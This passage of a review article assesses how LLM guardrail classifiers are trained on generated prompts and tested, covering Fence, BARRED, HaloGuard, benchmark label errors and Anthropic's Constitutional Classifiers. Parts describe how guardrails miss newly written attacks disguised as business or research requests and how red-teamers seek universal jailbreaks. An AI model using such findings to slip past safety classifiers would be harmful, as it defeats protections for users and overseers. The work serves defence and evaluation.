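where O is the optimiser, S_helpful lists the features that helped the discriminator and S_confusing lists those that misled it. As in ProTeGi, the feedback is a written explanation, but here it concerns how real a prompt looks, not whether a guardrail classified it correctly. The loop ends after a maximum number of runs, or earlier if the optimiser judges that further changes would bring negligible gains. Neither condition depends on the performance of a classifier trained on the prompts. Once the loop ends, the final instructions produce the training data.

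The training set for the off-topic guardrail had 250 real queries, all acceptable, and 250 generated ones, all off-topic. A classifier could therefore get every training example right by learning to detect generated text, but it would then let through real off-topic queries. This shortcut works less well the more closely the generated prompts resemble real ones, so their realism matters a great deal.

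Lakara and colleagues tested the method on two internal applications. An off-topic guardrail protects a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product, and a prompt injection guardrail protects a search engine for financial reports. The training data for the prompt injection guardrail had 500 real and 500 generated prompts. Half of the generated prompts were general injections, and half were specific to the application. The test sets contain only real queries labelled by people, with 154 acceptable and 46 prohibited queries for the off-topic guardrail and 467 acceptable and 114 prohibited for the prompt injection guardrail.

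| Classifier | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, data from the full loop | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 1B, data from a single pass | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 with a written prompt | 0.45 | 72% | 0.73 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |
| Always answering "safe" (calculated) | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |

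Accuracy is misleading on the off-topic test. A guardrail that labels every query "safe" gets 154 of the 200 right, or 77%, while the classifier trained with Fence gets 76%. The untrained model's scores match those of this always-"safe" guardrail on both tests, so it probably labeled nearly everything "safe".

The guardrail's macro F1 of 0.66 and accuracy of 76% together imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries, a coverage of only about 48%, and wrongly blocked about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones. The classifier trained on single-pass data caught about 2 of the 46, so the loop made a large difference, but the guardrail is still weak. The injection guardrail is much better, and the loop helped it less because the single-pass data were already good.

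By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 caught only about 2 of the off-topic queries and blocked about 12 acceptable ones. A model that capable is unlikely to do so badly with a clear rule. Another language model wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, to avoid bias from manual prompt engineering, and the prompt probably didn't match what the human annotators meant by off-topic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a small trained classifier would beat GPT-5.2 if GPT-5.2 were given a carefully revised definition.

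Lakara and colleagues originally optimised the discriminator's instructions as well as the generator's. The discriminator's initial instructions told it to judge only by language patterns, coherence and similar features of the text. After one iteration, they described it as a content safety expert and told it that real data are safe and synthetic data harmful. This distinguished the two, since every synthetic prompt was harmful and every real one harmless, but it rewarded the generator for fooling the discriminator with harmless prompts, which would enter the training data labelled as prohibited. The researchers therefore froze the discriminator and optimised only the generator.

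Fence needs several hundred real queries, so it can't solve the cold-start problem for a product that hasn't launched. It suits a product that has ordinary traffic but few recorded violations.

In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) addressed a similar mismatch in guardrails for responses. They wanted to detect health advice in a language model's answers, but people had written most of the existing labelled examples. For each example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what question the text might answer, then had it answer that question. The new text is on roughly the same subject but reads like a chatbot's output.

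A classifier trained on the original data was 81.3% accurate on HeAL, a benchmark for recognising health advice. Training on regenerated data gave 82.1%, and mixing the two gave 80.6%. The best result, 85.3%, came from training in two stages, first on a mixture of existing examples and generated text unrelated to health, then on text regenerated from health advice. GPT-4o scored 81.6%, but the two-stage classifier's lead over it is statistically significant only at 90% confidence. Cheng and colleagues report that swapping the kinds of generated text between the stages reduced accuracy to 81.3%. All four scores for that experiment are identical to those for Llama-3-70B in the same table, which may be a copying error.

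### Checking the labels

Regenerating a text can change its correct label. Cheng and colleagues regenerated 3,400 examples of health advice from one dataset, and by their own labelling only 54% of the new texts still contained advice. For another dataset the share was 18%. If they had copied the old labels, much of the training data would have been mislabelled.

Labelling texts in groups kept the manual work small. An existing classifier first sorted the new texts by predicted label, and an algorithm grouped similar ones into clusters. A person then labelled the text at the centre of each cluster, and every other text in the cluster received the same label. In spot checks of two texts per cluster, 87.5% to 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the dataset.

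Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, replaced the person with a debate between language models. A developer supplies a rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model then writes a difficult case that is meant to have a particular label, along with a reason for that label. The debate works as follows:

1. An advocate argues that the intended label is correct. It never changes its position.
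2. Two judges each choose a label. One has instructions to be lenient about what falls under the rule, and the other to be strict.
3. If they don't both choose the intended label, they read the other arguments and vote again.
4. If both agree with the intended label in either round, the case enters the training set. Otherwise the generator rewrites it using the judges' objections, and the new version goes through the same debate. After a fixed number of failures, the system discards the case.

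One of the rules forbids disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The generator was supposed to write a conversation that complied with this rule, but wrote one in which the chatbot gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the "compliant" label. In the rewritten version, the chatbot refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead. This version is a useful near-miss negative because it contains coordinates but discloses nobody's location.

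The researchers generated 1,000 training examples for each of four rules. The table gives accuracy on test sets labelled by people.

| Model | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Valid plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
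| GPT-5-mini, which generated the data | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

The trained GPT-4.1-nano did about as well on three of the rules as GPT-5-mini, which had written and judged its training examples, and much better on health advice. The test sets are small, with between 112 and 200 cases, and aren't samples of real traffic. The two conversation benchmarks supplied only 34 and 22 cases, so the researchers added more with human labels. For the plans, a person introduced faults into copies of 82 valid examples.

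To measure the value of the debate, Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on data prepared in three ways.

| Preparation | Accuracy, human test set | Accuracy, synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and rewriting | 85% | 99% |
| No checking | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticises and revises its own examples | 53% | 65% |

Mazza and Levi conclude that the unchecked examples contained many wrong labels. They think self-revision did poorly because a single model tends to reinforce its first judgment. The ablation table doesn't show which rule or classifier was tested, though the 85% and 99% are closest to Qwen2.5 14B's results on health advice. If those were the model and rule tested, the untrained model scored 60% on the human test set, and training on unchecked data didn't usefully improve it.

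The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting labels, because the unchecked version also loses the rewriting step. Some of the gain may come from rewritten cases being clearer or more useful as examples. It would help to know how well a classifier does when the system discards rejected cases and generates new ones instead of rewriting them.

Debate also can't settle what a vague rule means. GPT-5-mini plays every part, so if it misreads the rule, the advocate and both judges can share the error. When the judges disagree, rewriting may remove the question that divided them. In one health example, a chatbot described the symptoms of three forms of conjunctivitis without recommending anything. One judge labeled this health advice and the other did not. The rewritten answer names the three forms and leaves out the symptoms. It is easier to label, but the classifier can't learn from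 it whether describing symptoms counts as advice. A developer could learn more by reading the disputed cases and clarifying the rule, as OpenAI's policy experts did in 2023.

The plain-language summary of *BARRED* says organisations can build guardrails "without hiring annotation teams". That is true of the training data, but people still labelled or verified every test set. The debate-trained classifier's measured accuracy was 85% on the human test set and 99% on the synthetic one.

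### Getting more varied prompts

A language model asked repeatedly for prompts on one subject tends to repeat the same few ideas. BARRED counters this by first dividing the subject into dimensions. For the GPS rule, one dimension might be what the coordinates refer to. The model lists the possible values of each dimension, such as a named employee or a public landmark, with an estimated probability for each. Asking for the whole list produces values that are less obvious than those the model gives when asked for a single example. The system then draws a dimension, a value and a label at random for each new case.

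Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on data generated from different numbers of values, repeating each experiment five times with a new random selection. As the number of values grew, accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off, so a moderate number of well-chosen values was enough for most of the gain. The share of test cases that a language model rated as relevant to at least one of the values also grew.

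*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, instead gets variety by using many generators. It describes guardrails against threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection and requests that would make an agent delete files. The project divided these threats into 185 variants and gave each variant's definition to 74 open-source language models. Each model wrote risky prompts or responses, along with acceptable ones that resembled them. One risky example per model and variant then served as a seed for a second round of generation. Translation extended the data to 133 languages, and the final training set for the query guardrail had about 935,000 prompts.

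A separate model labelled every example, and the pipeline discarded those whose label differed from the intended one. A larger model then checked the rest. For the project's own test sets, seven models voted on each label and at least four had to agree. Voting should catch individual mistakes better than a single model can. However, the two models that checked the training data were among the seven voters, so a misreading they share could affect both the training and test labels.

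All four versions of the guardrail had an F1 of at least 94% on the project's own tests. On 3,435 prompts adapted from five public benchmarks, the largest version scored 91.3%. This small difference may understate the drop in performance, because 67% of the prompts in the outside test are risky, a higher proportion than in the project's own query test. A guardrail that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 81% on the outside test, compared with 63% on the query test. The outside test also has less independent material than its size implies, because the project produced most of it by translating 562 English originals.

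*SingGuard-NSFA* gives good reasons to expect 74 generators to produce more varied attacks than a single generator would. But its overall results don't measure that benefit, because the guardrails also had a large training set, several rounds of label checking and paired examples.

### Near-miss pairs and rules fixed in advance

Varied prompts can still teach a classifier the wrong distinction. If nearly every training prompt that mentions malware is harmful, the classifier can learn to block any prompt containing the word, including a security analyst's question about how to remove malware. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a guardrail designed to prevent this. The guardrail follows the approach of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in which a model generates training data based on content specified by written rules.

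The rules, or constitution, consist of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. The team fixed them before generating any prompts. This differs from the loops that rewrite a definition and its tests together. Imported benchmark prompts could influence the wording of the training data but not what the rules allowed. Because each training prompt belongs to a subcategory, the team can see which parts of the rules have too few examples and trace repeated errors to a particular policy. Fixing the rules doesn't guarantee a sensible boundary, and a mistake in a rule would affect every prompt generated from it.

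For each harmful subcategory, the rules list words that also occur in legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most likely to cause confusion. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses are fire investigation and fire science education. The generator writes a harmful prompt and its acceptable counterpart together, changing the purpose but keeping the subject and as much of the vocabulary as possible. The acceptable prompt takes one of nine approaches, such as legal, historical or clinical. If a subcategory has no counterpart, the build stops with an error.

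The team applied disguises such as role-play and unusual encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. It also kept both members of a pair, with all their variations and translations, in the same data split. Otherwise a classifier could train on the arson request and be tested on the fire investigator's question, which would be easier than a test on a new subject.

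Of the 1.26 million records, 48% are near-miss negatives, 35% are harmful prompts and 17% are ordinary acceptable prompts. The near-miss negatives are also acceptable, and training on them should keep the guardrail from blocking legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. The ordinary prompts should keep it from blocking everyday requests because of an aggressive tone or odd formatting.

The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% across seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best other open model tested. It wrongly blocked 4.3% of acceptable prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged about 92%, but the report gives inconsistent error rates for it. One table lists 3.5% of acceptable prompts wrongly blocked and 9.6% of harmful ones missed, while another lists 4.7% and 7.7%.

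Some of the training prompts imitated the style of examples in the training portions, not the test portions, of four of the seven benchmarks. The shared style may explain part of the advantage. The larger version led its best competitor by 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuardTest, both of which had related style examples in training. But it trailed by 3.4 points on Aegis, another listed style source, and led by 6.4 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which isn't listed.

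The team also reviewed 1,420 errors and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51.5% of them. Most of these were prompts that the benchmark called harmful and the guardrail allowed, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting the labels reduced the share of harmful prompts that the smaller version missed from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections seem reasonable, but the reviewers used HaloGuard's own rules to decide which labels were wrong. The lower figure therefore measures how well the guardrail follows those rules, and the original figure also includes cases where the benchmark's rules were stricter.

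*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report what happens if the pairs are replaced by ordinary acceptable prompts, so we can't tell from its scores how much the pairing helps. An early failure in other languages is more informative. The team at first translated only harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Fence's designers faced a similar problem with generated text. If one feature appears mainly in the prohibited examples, the classifier can learn that feature instead of the rule.

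The team then translated both sides of each pair, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The smaller version still blocked 68.5% of acceptable prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. The larger version blocked 60.7% and 52.6%. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages. Its figures contradict that, because harmful prompts were an even smaller share of the data for European languages and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guardrail did much better. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make the guardrail miss violations than block too many acceptable prompts.

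The team checked performance on a public multilingual benchmark at every major training iteration and used the results to adjust the mix of training data. That benchmark therefore served as a validation set, even though the report calls it a true test on unfamiliar data.

### Iteration, variety or better labels

Only some of these studies changed one part of the method and measured the result. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to this, all on test sets that weren't made up of synthetic prompts.

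| Change | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the generator's instructions | Fence, off-topic | Macro F1 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Optimise the generator's instructions | Fence, injection | Macro F1 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Check labels by debate and rewrite failures | BARRED | Accuracy 58% | 85% |
| Have one model revise its own examples | BARRED | Accuracy 58% | 53% |
| Replace existing examples with regenerated text | Backprompting | Accuracy 81.3% | 82.1% |

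Fence has the clearest evidence that iteration helps, since the only intended difference between its two datasets was whether the generator's instructions had been iteratively refined. The off-topic gain is too large to be due to chance in a small test set. But Lakara and colleagues report one result per method, so another training run or set of generated prompts might give a noticeably different gain.

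Iteration didn't help when BARRED's generator only criticised its own work. Fence's loop had information that the generator lacked, because it had real queries to compare with. BARRED's debate had no outside data, but its judges had different instructions, and a case had to satisfy both.

Better labels probably account for much of BARRED's 27-point gain, although rewriting contributed an unknown amount. The size of the gain also depends on how inaccurate the original labels were. BARRED generates cases near the boundary, where the text often doesn't match its intended label. Chua and colleagues used the intended labels and did well on their own test, perhaps because it is easier to write a prompt that has nothing to do with healthcare than a medical answer that stops just short of advice. A developer who adds near-miss negatives can therefore expect to spend more effort checking labels.

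The evidence that variety helps comes mainly from BARRED, which tested different numbers of values and found a diminishing benefit. The rationale for near-miss pairs is persuasive, and HaloGuard's translation failure gives it some support, but the pairs' effect has not been measured directly. A fairly simple test would be to train one classifier on the pairs and another on the same harmful prompts with an equal number of unrelated acceptable ones, then compare their false positive rates on real questions about dangerous subjects.

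## Studies comparing generated tests with real prompts

BARRED's classifier did much better on synthetic cases than on human-labelled ones. A gap like this can arise when the model that writes the tests also writes the definition or the training data and leaves the same cases out of both. It can also come from wrong test labels, or from real prompts that differ in wording, length or subject matter. Each cause needs a different remedy. Some of the evidence is about guardrails, but the rest is about chatbots and search engines and applies only by analogy.

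### Models that write their own tests

If a model leaves a kind of request out of the definition it drafts, it will probably leave it out of the tests too. A bank's guardrail could then let through every question asked on someone else's behalf, such as "My brother got a bonus. Which funds would suit him?", and still reach 90% coverage on those tests.

The closest measurement of this effect comes from exams for language models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested every model on every benchmark. Some benchmarks were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as

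self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics benchmark would therefore look about 10% better than average on its own benchmark.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language |
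|---|---|---|
| The answer key, for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions, with another model rewording and answering them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording, for human-written questions and answers | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys mattered most, because a model taking its own test tends to repeat the mistakes it made in the key. The choice of questions mattered much less. However, the subjects of these exams were fixed in advance, whereas someone writing a guardrail test has to imagine everything users might ask, so blind spots could easily matter more than they did here.

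A wrong label inflates a guardrail's score only if the guardrail makes the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are less likely in Daystrom, where Claude writes the labels and a separate vendor's classifier gives the verdicts, than when a developer fine-tunes a classifier on one model's output and uses the same model to label the test.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar arrangement with chatbots in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks, with 500 and 805 questions. The leakage score measures how much judges favor their own students, relative to the average win rate each student gets from the two judges being compared. If each judge gives its own student a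 win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth above 50%.

The scores averaged 24–28% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16–22% for LLaMA and Gemini, and only about 0–2% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. Gemini may account for most of the favouritism. Alternatively, GPT-4o and LLaMA may have similar preferences even though different companies made them, in which case a test writer from another vendor may not be very independent.

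Neither experiment involved guardrails, and the equivalent guardrail experiment does not seem to exist. It would be fairly cheap. Two models, A and B, would each write a definition and a set of tests for the same instruction, and the developer would run both definitions on both sets. If C(A, B) is the coverage of A's definition on B's tests, then

own-test advantage = [C(A, A) + C(B, B) − C(A, B) − C(B, A)] / 2

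Subtracting the models' average coverage on each other's tests from their average coverage on their own tests cancels out any overall difference in the quality of the definitions or the difficulty of the tests. If coverage were 92% and 90% on their own tests and 80% and 84% on each other's, the advantage would be 9 percentage points. This comparison would not reveal cases that both models overlook.

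### Violations that don't violate the rule

Label errors are common even in established guardrail datasets. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of how training on users' intentions affects safety classifiers, compared human judgments with the original labels in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset. The annotators agreed with 72.5% of the labels. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, apparently as shares of all prompts. A guardrail that matched these annotators perfectly would be only 72.5% accurate measured against the original labels.

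Such errors can make a worse guardrail look better. Suppose a share e of the "violating" test prompts are really acceptable, and a guardrail blocks a share b of those. Then

measured TPR = (1 − e) × true TPR + e × b

If e is 10%, a guardrail with a true TPR of 95% that blocks 5% of the mislabelled prompts has a measured TPR of 86%. A second guardrail with a true TPR of 92% that blocks 80% of them has a measured TPR of 91%. A loop with a 90% target would reject the first guardrail and accept the second. The loop might also revise the first guardrail's definition until that guardrail blocked the mislabelled prompts too.

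These errors probably cluster around sensitive subjects. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying written safety policies, gives examples from the BeaverTails dataset in which annotators labelled factual, harmless content unsafe because of its subject. It also gives examples from HarmBench in which annotators missed violations presented as professional work. But the corrections follow rules the project chose itself, as they do in HaloGuard's review of benchmark labels.

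The correct label often depends on which policy applies. *PolyGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation tool for 17 languages, found harmless prompts in two datasets designed to provoke unsafe answers. The project had GPT-4o relabel them twice, once under each of two published guardrail policies, and kept both sets of labels. A developer who uses a public benchmark has the same problem. If a bank's guardrail is defined to cover only investment advice, it is right to allow a question about making weapons, but the benchmark may count that as an error.

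### Accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset

Guardrails can also do much worse on prompts from new sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin used them to train and test linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The first test was the usual one, on new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. For the second, Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out.

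The main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across the four language models tested, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Testing on an ordinary held-out set did not reveal this drop, as AUC there was 0.997.

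Accuracy varied much more between datasets. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. On ordinary emails from the company Enron, all harmless, the share wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. These comparisons are slightly rough because the two tests used different samples from each dataset.

One possible reason for the gap is that the classifiers learned to recognise the datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also large on datasets containing both kinds of prompt, averaging 12.5 points, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard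 remedies, such as reweighting the training data, and none came close to eliminating it.

Fresh prompts from the same generator resemble Fomin's ordinary held-out set, so they can't show whether a classifier depends on the generator's habits.

A small guardrail study found a milder drop. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 on its own synthetic test and 0.91 on attacks converted to text from a public network-security dataset. On authentic messages from roadside equipment, which the researchers had altered to create the attacks, the AUC was 0.89. Neither outside test therefore shows how the classifier handles attacks that people wrote for this kind of system.

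### Newly written attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten published guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. For the nine guardrails with separate figures for the two sets, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

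These drops are hard to interpret because the mix of acceptable and unacceptable prompts also changed. About 500 of the public prompts were acceptable, compared with 10 of the new ones. The table therefore includes approximate TPRs, calculated from Young's totals by assuming that each guardrail allowed all ten acceptable new prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | TPR, public | TPR, new | Acceptable prompts blocked, all sources |
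|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% | 8.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 2.7% |

Qwen3Guard missed far more of the new attacks, but LlamaGuard-3-8B missed most attacks in both sets, and its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because the new set had fewer acceptable prompts for it to get right. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B might be better choices where new attacks are likely, because their accuracy fell least. But both blocked over a third of acceptable prompts, which barely lowered their accuracy because 93% of the test prompts were prohibited. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would have had an accuracy of 93%, higher than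 any of these guardrails.

Young wrote the new prompts himself and acknowledges that this may have favoured kinds of attack he expected to work. Some labels are also debatable. In one example, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A help desk might consider this suspicious, but a guardrail trained on categories such as violence and hate may have no rule against it. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may not have been applying the rules the guardrails had learned.

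The new prompts aren't a sample of real traffic either. Hundreds of the public prompts were real jailbreak attempts from 2022 and 2023. The experiment is good evidence that some guardrails fail on unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't measure their error rates in actual use.

Changing only the ratio of harmless to malicious prompts can have a large effect on some scores. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which also compared guardrails on familiar and unseen datasets, used 9,543 harmless and 1,844 malicious prompts for the familiar test and 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious ones for the unseen test. A guardrail with a TPR and TNR of 90% on both tests would have an F1 of about 0.74 on the first and 0.39 on the second. Comparing TPR and TNR separately avoids this problem.

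### Generated prompts can be too easy or too hard

Fomin and Young compared familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones, whereas Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, compared generated prompts with human-written ones, using four unnamed chatbots. For the generic prompts, they asked a language model for queries about medical advice or self-harm. For the "grounded" prompts, a fine-tuned model divided each subject into three levels of subtopics. Another model searched for published sources on each subtopic and extracted details such as the country and the people affected. The system then put these details into a template to generate the queries.

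The table gives the share of answers that another language model judged to be failures. For medical queries, a failure is an answer without any warning or disclosure.

| Chatbot | Medical: human | Medical: generic | Medical: grounded | Self-harm: human | Self-harm: generic | Self-harm: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
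| C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

Generic prompts made the chatbots look much safer on medical questions than human-written prompts did. Grounded prompts made them look less safe, with a failure rate about five times as high for chatbot C on self-harm. Rashid and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to find failures, but it is as much of a problem as an easy test for anyone estimating how often a chatbot fails in use. The human-written prompts came from published datasets, so they aren't a sample of chatbot traffic either.

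The researchers also ran the self-harm queries through three guardrails. One let through 13.7% of the human-written queries and 56.4% of the grounded ones, which the researchers present as a deficiency. But a query about self-harm doesn't necessarily break a rule. Some of the grounded queries were written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals, and a guardrail might be right to allow those, so the 56.4% may include acceptable queries as well as missed violations.

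The difference in wording is clearer in search queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni et al., 2025) compared 51 real search queries with 31 written by language models. The real queries were generally shorter and used "what" about twice as often. A guardrail tested only on long, fully explained investment questions might do worse when a customer types "best funds?"

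### The right order and the right error rate

A test with the wrong difficulty can still identify the better of two classifiers. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) proposes measuring this with synthetic ranking agreement, the share of system pairs that rank in the same order on synthetic data as on real data. The table gives this share for several of these studies, counting ties as disagreements. Young compares public prompts with newly written ones, so that comparison isn't strictly synthetic against real.

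| Comparison | Systems | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Young, public and new prompts | 9 guardrails | 19 of 36 |
| Rashid and colleagues, medical, generic and human | 4 chatbots | 1 of 6 |
| Rashid and colleagues, medical, grounded and human | 4 chatbots | 4 of 6 |
| Rashid and colleagues, self-harm, generic and human | 4 chatbots | 3 of 6 |
| Rashid and colleagues, self-harm, grounded and human | 4 chatbots | 6 of 6 |

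Guessing would get about half the pairs right. Grounded prompts did better than generic ones. For self-harm, they greatly overstated every failure rate but ranked the four chatbots in exactly the human order, which a random ranking would match 1 time in 24.

The strongest favourable evidence again concerns search. *STCALIR* (2026), a test collection for Algerian legal documents, compared rankings of 11 search systems under human and partly synthetic relevance labels. The correlations imply that both kinds of label put 50 to 52 of the 55 pairs of systems in the same order. The project's stated aim is to compare systems, not to reproduce their exact scores. Rahmani and colleagues similarly found that using GPT-4 instead of people to judge the results changed the order of systems less than their scores, though the tests tended to favour systems built on GPT-4. In their statistical model, GPT-4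 judging raised one standard score by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ranking classifiers in a guardrail loop is harder than ranking the methods in these search studies. *STCALIR* compared very different search methods, whereas a guardrail loop compares versions of one definition that may differ by a few words. A small bias in the test toward one phrasing could reverse their order. The ranking can also be wrong for quite different classifiers, as it was for the two that Chua and colleagues trained.

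As with a reused test, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct scores. A test that overstates every TPR by 15 points will still rank the definitions correctly, but it will report a TPR of 75% as 90%.

### What the remedies remove

Using another model family to write the tests, as Uber did for PAGE, should reduce shared blind spots, and using several is better. When Yuan and colleagues combined benchmarks from several models and applied their other corrections, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Some of the drop in self-bias is dilution, since a model that writes a seventh of the questions gets only a seventh of the advantage. Comparing answers between models raised label accuracy, as judged by another language model, only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than a tenth of the labels were still wrong.

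Checking labels by hand can catch those errors. Reviewers checked 700 items from Rashid and colleagues' pipeline and found 60 errors (8.6%), even after the team had calibrated the automatic rater. A developer with a 40-prompt test can check every label. For a larger test, finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen labels gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of all the labels are wrong. The checker needs to know the rule's purpose, because someone who has only the written definition may misread it the same way the model did.

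Automatic labels are adequate for some tasks. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) used 1,638 examples to test a method for scoring answers to open questions. The method ordered pairs of answers correctly 84.9% of the time under synthetic labels and 87.2% under human labels. But judging whether an answer is correct may be easier than deciding whether a borderline question counts as investment advice.

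Real seed prompts, which Fence used for its training data, can also make the wording and subject matter of generated tests more realistic. They don't help a test cover kinds of request missing from the seeds, and the seeds shouldn't appear in the test. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail that adapts to new threats in production, sets aside at least 30 seed examples per threat before drawing its test sets from real traffic. It also uses attacks from an independent source and six public benchmarks.

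Testing on independent sources like these shows how much a score depends on where the prompts came from, but it doesn't improve the classifier on new prompts. The sources may also follow different labeling rules. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as content moderators on seven benchmarks and keeps each benchmark's own definition of harm. A bank would have to relabel borrowed prompts under its own definition, then report the TPR and TNR for each source. In Fomin's experiment, an average over all the datasets would have hidden that the classifier flagged about one in six ordinary emails.

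## Human red-team trials of classifiers trained from written rules

When a guardrail blocks one wording, an attacker can try another and build on whatever gets through. A fixed set of test prompts can't adapt this way. Red-teaming imitates attackers by asking people to try to break a system, often for a reward. Anthropic has published several such trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are guardrails trained mostly on generated prompts. The classifiers are designed to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

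The trials looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of prohibited questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with most of them.

### From written rules to trained classifiers

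The training process starts with a constitution of permitted and prohibited categories:

1. People write the constitution. For chemical weapons, the prohibited categories include producing and weaponizing certain chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.
2. A language model trained to answer any request writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.
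3. Further models and scripts vary the data by translating it, paraphrasing it and imitating known jailbreaks.
4. For the prototype, automated red-teaming supplies additional attacks.
5. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless prompts and responses from contractors.

The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier scores the response after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the response if the score passes a threshold. A stopped response can't resume, so one brief false alarm is enough to spoil a harmless answer. Training therefore shifts gradually from the current score to the highest score so far:

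training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

As ω rises from 0 to 1, the classifier learns to give a high score only when it is confident that the whole response will be harmful.

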